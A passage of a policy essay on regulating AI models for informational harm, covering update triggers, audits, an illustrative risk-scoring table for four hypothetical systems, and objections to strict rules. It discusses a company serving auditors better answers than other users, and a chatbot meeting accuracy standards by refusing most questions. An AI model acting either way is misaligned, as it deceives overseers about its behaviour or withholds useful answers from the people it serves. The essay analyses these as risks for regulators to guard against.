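The company also has to recognise which updates need a trial. Under Google's policy, a new version of a model needs another full assessment for dangerous capabilities only if a meaningful gain in capability or a material gain in performance could undermine the earlier case for releasing it. An update that mainly makes a model more flattering might not qualify. For informational harm, a better trigger would be any substantial change in how the model answers a large number of people.

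### Monitoring and outside audits

After release, outside researchers can look for problems that the company didn't expect. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data for this purpose. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

OpenAI plans to introduce adverts in ChatGPT across Europe, and it will also have to publish a record of them. This record should help researchers study paid attempts to steer users' choices, but it won't reveal a slant in ChatGPT's answers.

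Private conversations are much harder to audit than adverts. Researchers without special approval have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. They can send test questions, but a company that recognised their accounts could give them better answers than other users get. An auditor could avoid this problem by choosing a sample of real conversations to examine, though users would lose some privacy.

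### Four systems, scored two ways

Consider four AI systems:

- **Calendar agent:** it moves meetings for a firm's 40 staff without asking for approval.
- **Answer engine:** it answers questions on any subject for 100 million people.
- **Hospital tool:** it summarises patients' records for 200 doctors and can't edit the records.
- **Campaign model:** it is a small open model that a political campaign has tuned to argue for its candidate, and 5,000 voters talk to it.

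In AWS's matrix, the calendar agent would be in Scope 3 and the others in Scope 1, the lowest. On Huang's scale, the calendar agent would score 6 out of 9 if it had medium independence. The others would score 1 if they only responded to requests.

The table uses a broader scheme, which scores each system from 1 (least worrying) to 3 on access and five other factors. It also includes an accurate online encyclopedia for comparison. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

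| System | Access | Reach | Seriousness of decisions | Sameness of answers | Difficulty of checking | Slowness of correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Answer engine | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Hospital tool | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Campaign model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Encyclopedia | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

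The calendar agent drops from first to last because staff would soon notice a misplaced meeting and could easily move it back. The answer engine comes first because it has a huge audience, some of whom ask about medicine or voting, and a fault in the model could affect many users. Doctors can check the hospital tool's summaries against the full records, but they use the tool because they don't have time to read everything. The campaign model scores 3 for sameness because it always argues for the same candidate, and 3 for correction because the campaign doesn't want to correct it.

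The broader scheme is also flawed. It ranks the encyclopedia above the hospital tool, even though the encyclopedia is accurate and a missing allergy in a hospital summary could kill a patient. Half of the encyclopedia's points come from reach and sameness, which are harmful only when an article is wrong and otherwise give many people the same correct information.

The campaign model also ranks above the hospital tool, but it is unlikely to change an election. If it had the same effect on vote choice as in the US experiment, and a third of that effect lasted until election day, it would gain its candidate about 35 votes (5,000 × 0.021 × 1/3).

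Multiplying the scores, as the expected-harm formula does, wouldn't fix either mistake. The campaign model would score 54, the encyclopedia 27 and the hospital tool 24. On a scale from 1 to 3, the answer engine's reach counts as three times the campaign model's, when it is 20,000 times as large.

Liu and colleagues' rule puts any system with at least one 3 in the high tier. It would move the hospital tool up, but also the other four systems, including the calendar agent, because each of them has a 3.

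The scores are more useful for deciding which checks each system needs than for ranking them:

- The calendar agent needs limited permissions and an undo button.
- The answer engine needs gradual updates and published error rates for each high-stakes subject.
- The hospital should test how often summaries leave out something important and how often doctors notice.
- The campaign should tell voters who runs the chatbot.

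The encyclopedia would need an accuracy check because it reaches many people, but if it passed, it would face no further requirements. If the hospital later connected its tool to an agent that orders medicines, it should assess the two together. Liu and colleagues give a group of connected agents the highest tier of any member.

### Would regulators have to judge what is true?

A government that can punish wrong answers might also punish answers it dislikes. This is a serious objection to rules on political slant, because questions such as how much immigration a country should allow have no official neutral answer. The objection defeats any threshold that requires a regulator to choose a neutral answer.

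The objection is much weaker for registration deadlines and approved drug doses, because assessors can check answers against a published source. Official medical advice sometimes changes, so assessors should leave out questions that experts still dispute. Gradual release and rules about publishing error rates don't require a regulator to settle political disputes either.

Persuasion trials measure how far people's views move, not whether the new views are right, so a model that talks people out of conspiracy theories could score as badly as one that talks people into them. Someone would still have to decide which beliefs were true to tell the two apart. A high score is therefore a reason to examine how a company instructs and uses its model, but not enough to block a release. A regulator could also require companies to disclose any instructions to favour one side, though this wouldn't reveal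 a slant the model picked up in training.

### Small or negative marginal risk

An answer engine that makes many mistakes may still mislead fewer people than ordinary search would, so having many users or giving many wrong answers in total isn't enough reason to restrict a service. Regulators can still reasonably require large services to measure their errors, because nobody can tell how much risk a service adds without comparing it with search. The comparison should cover each high-stakes subject separately, because an overall average can hide dangerous errors.

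The objection has little force against gradual release, in which the company compares the new version with the one people already use. If the new version misleads more people, the company can keep the old one, whether or not both are better than search.

### Small models and slow harms

Small open models can be about as persuasive as some much larger ones, so a capability threshold that covers only the most advanced models would miss the campaign model in the example. Testing the original open model wouldn't solve this, because other people can modify and redistribute it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* warns that an evaluation of the original doesn't transfer to modified versions.

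This means that thresholds for advanced models won't keep persuasive AI out of political campaigns. Rules for campaigns and the platforms that carry their messages would be more useful, because a small model still needs an audience. For companies that already have an audience, the number of users is the best trigger for a persuasion trial, whatever the size of the model.

Google argues that manipulation does harm slowly enough for society to respond. This argument is a good reason not to block a model just because it might gradually shift opinions, but a company that relies on it should have to explain how it would notice such a shift.

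Someone who misses a voter registration deadline because of a wrong answer may be unable to vote, and someone who gets bad advice during a brain haemorrhage may die within hours. Monitoring after release can protect later users but not these people, so companies should test answers about voting deadlines and medical emergencies before release.

### What if strict rules withhold useful answers?

A company can meet a strict accuracy standard by refusing most questions. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot a question about medicines, and it gives 2% of them, or 20 people, a wrong answer. Under a strict new rule, it refuses 900 of the questions and gets 1% of the other 100 wrong, so one person gets a wrong answer. If the 900 people it refused use ordinary search instead, and 4% of them get a wrong answer there, that adds 36 people. The rule halves the chatbot's error rate but nearly doubles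 the number of people who get a wrong answer, from 20 to 37.

If the 900 people asked a pharmacist instead, far fewer of them would probably get misleading answers. An assessor therefore needs to know both how often the chatbot refuses and where people go afterward. The objection rules out standards that count only wrong answers, since a chatbot could pass them by refusing every question, but not standards that also require a minimum share of correct and useful answers.
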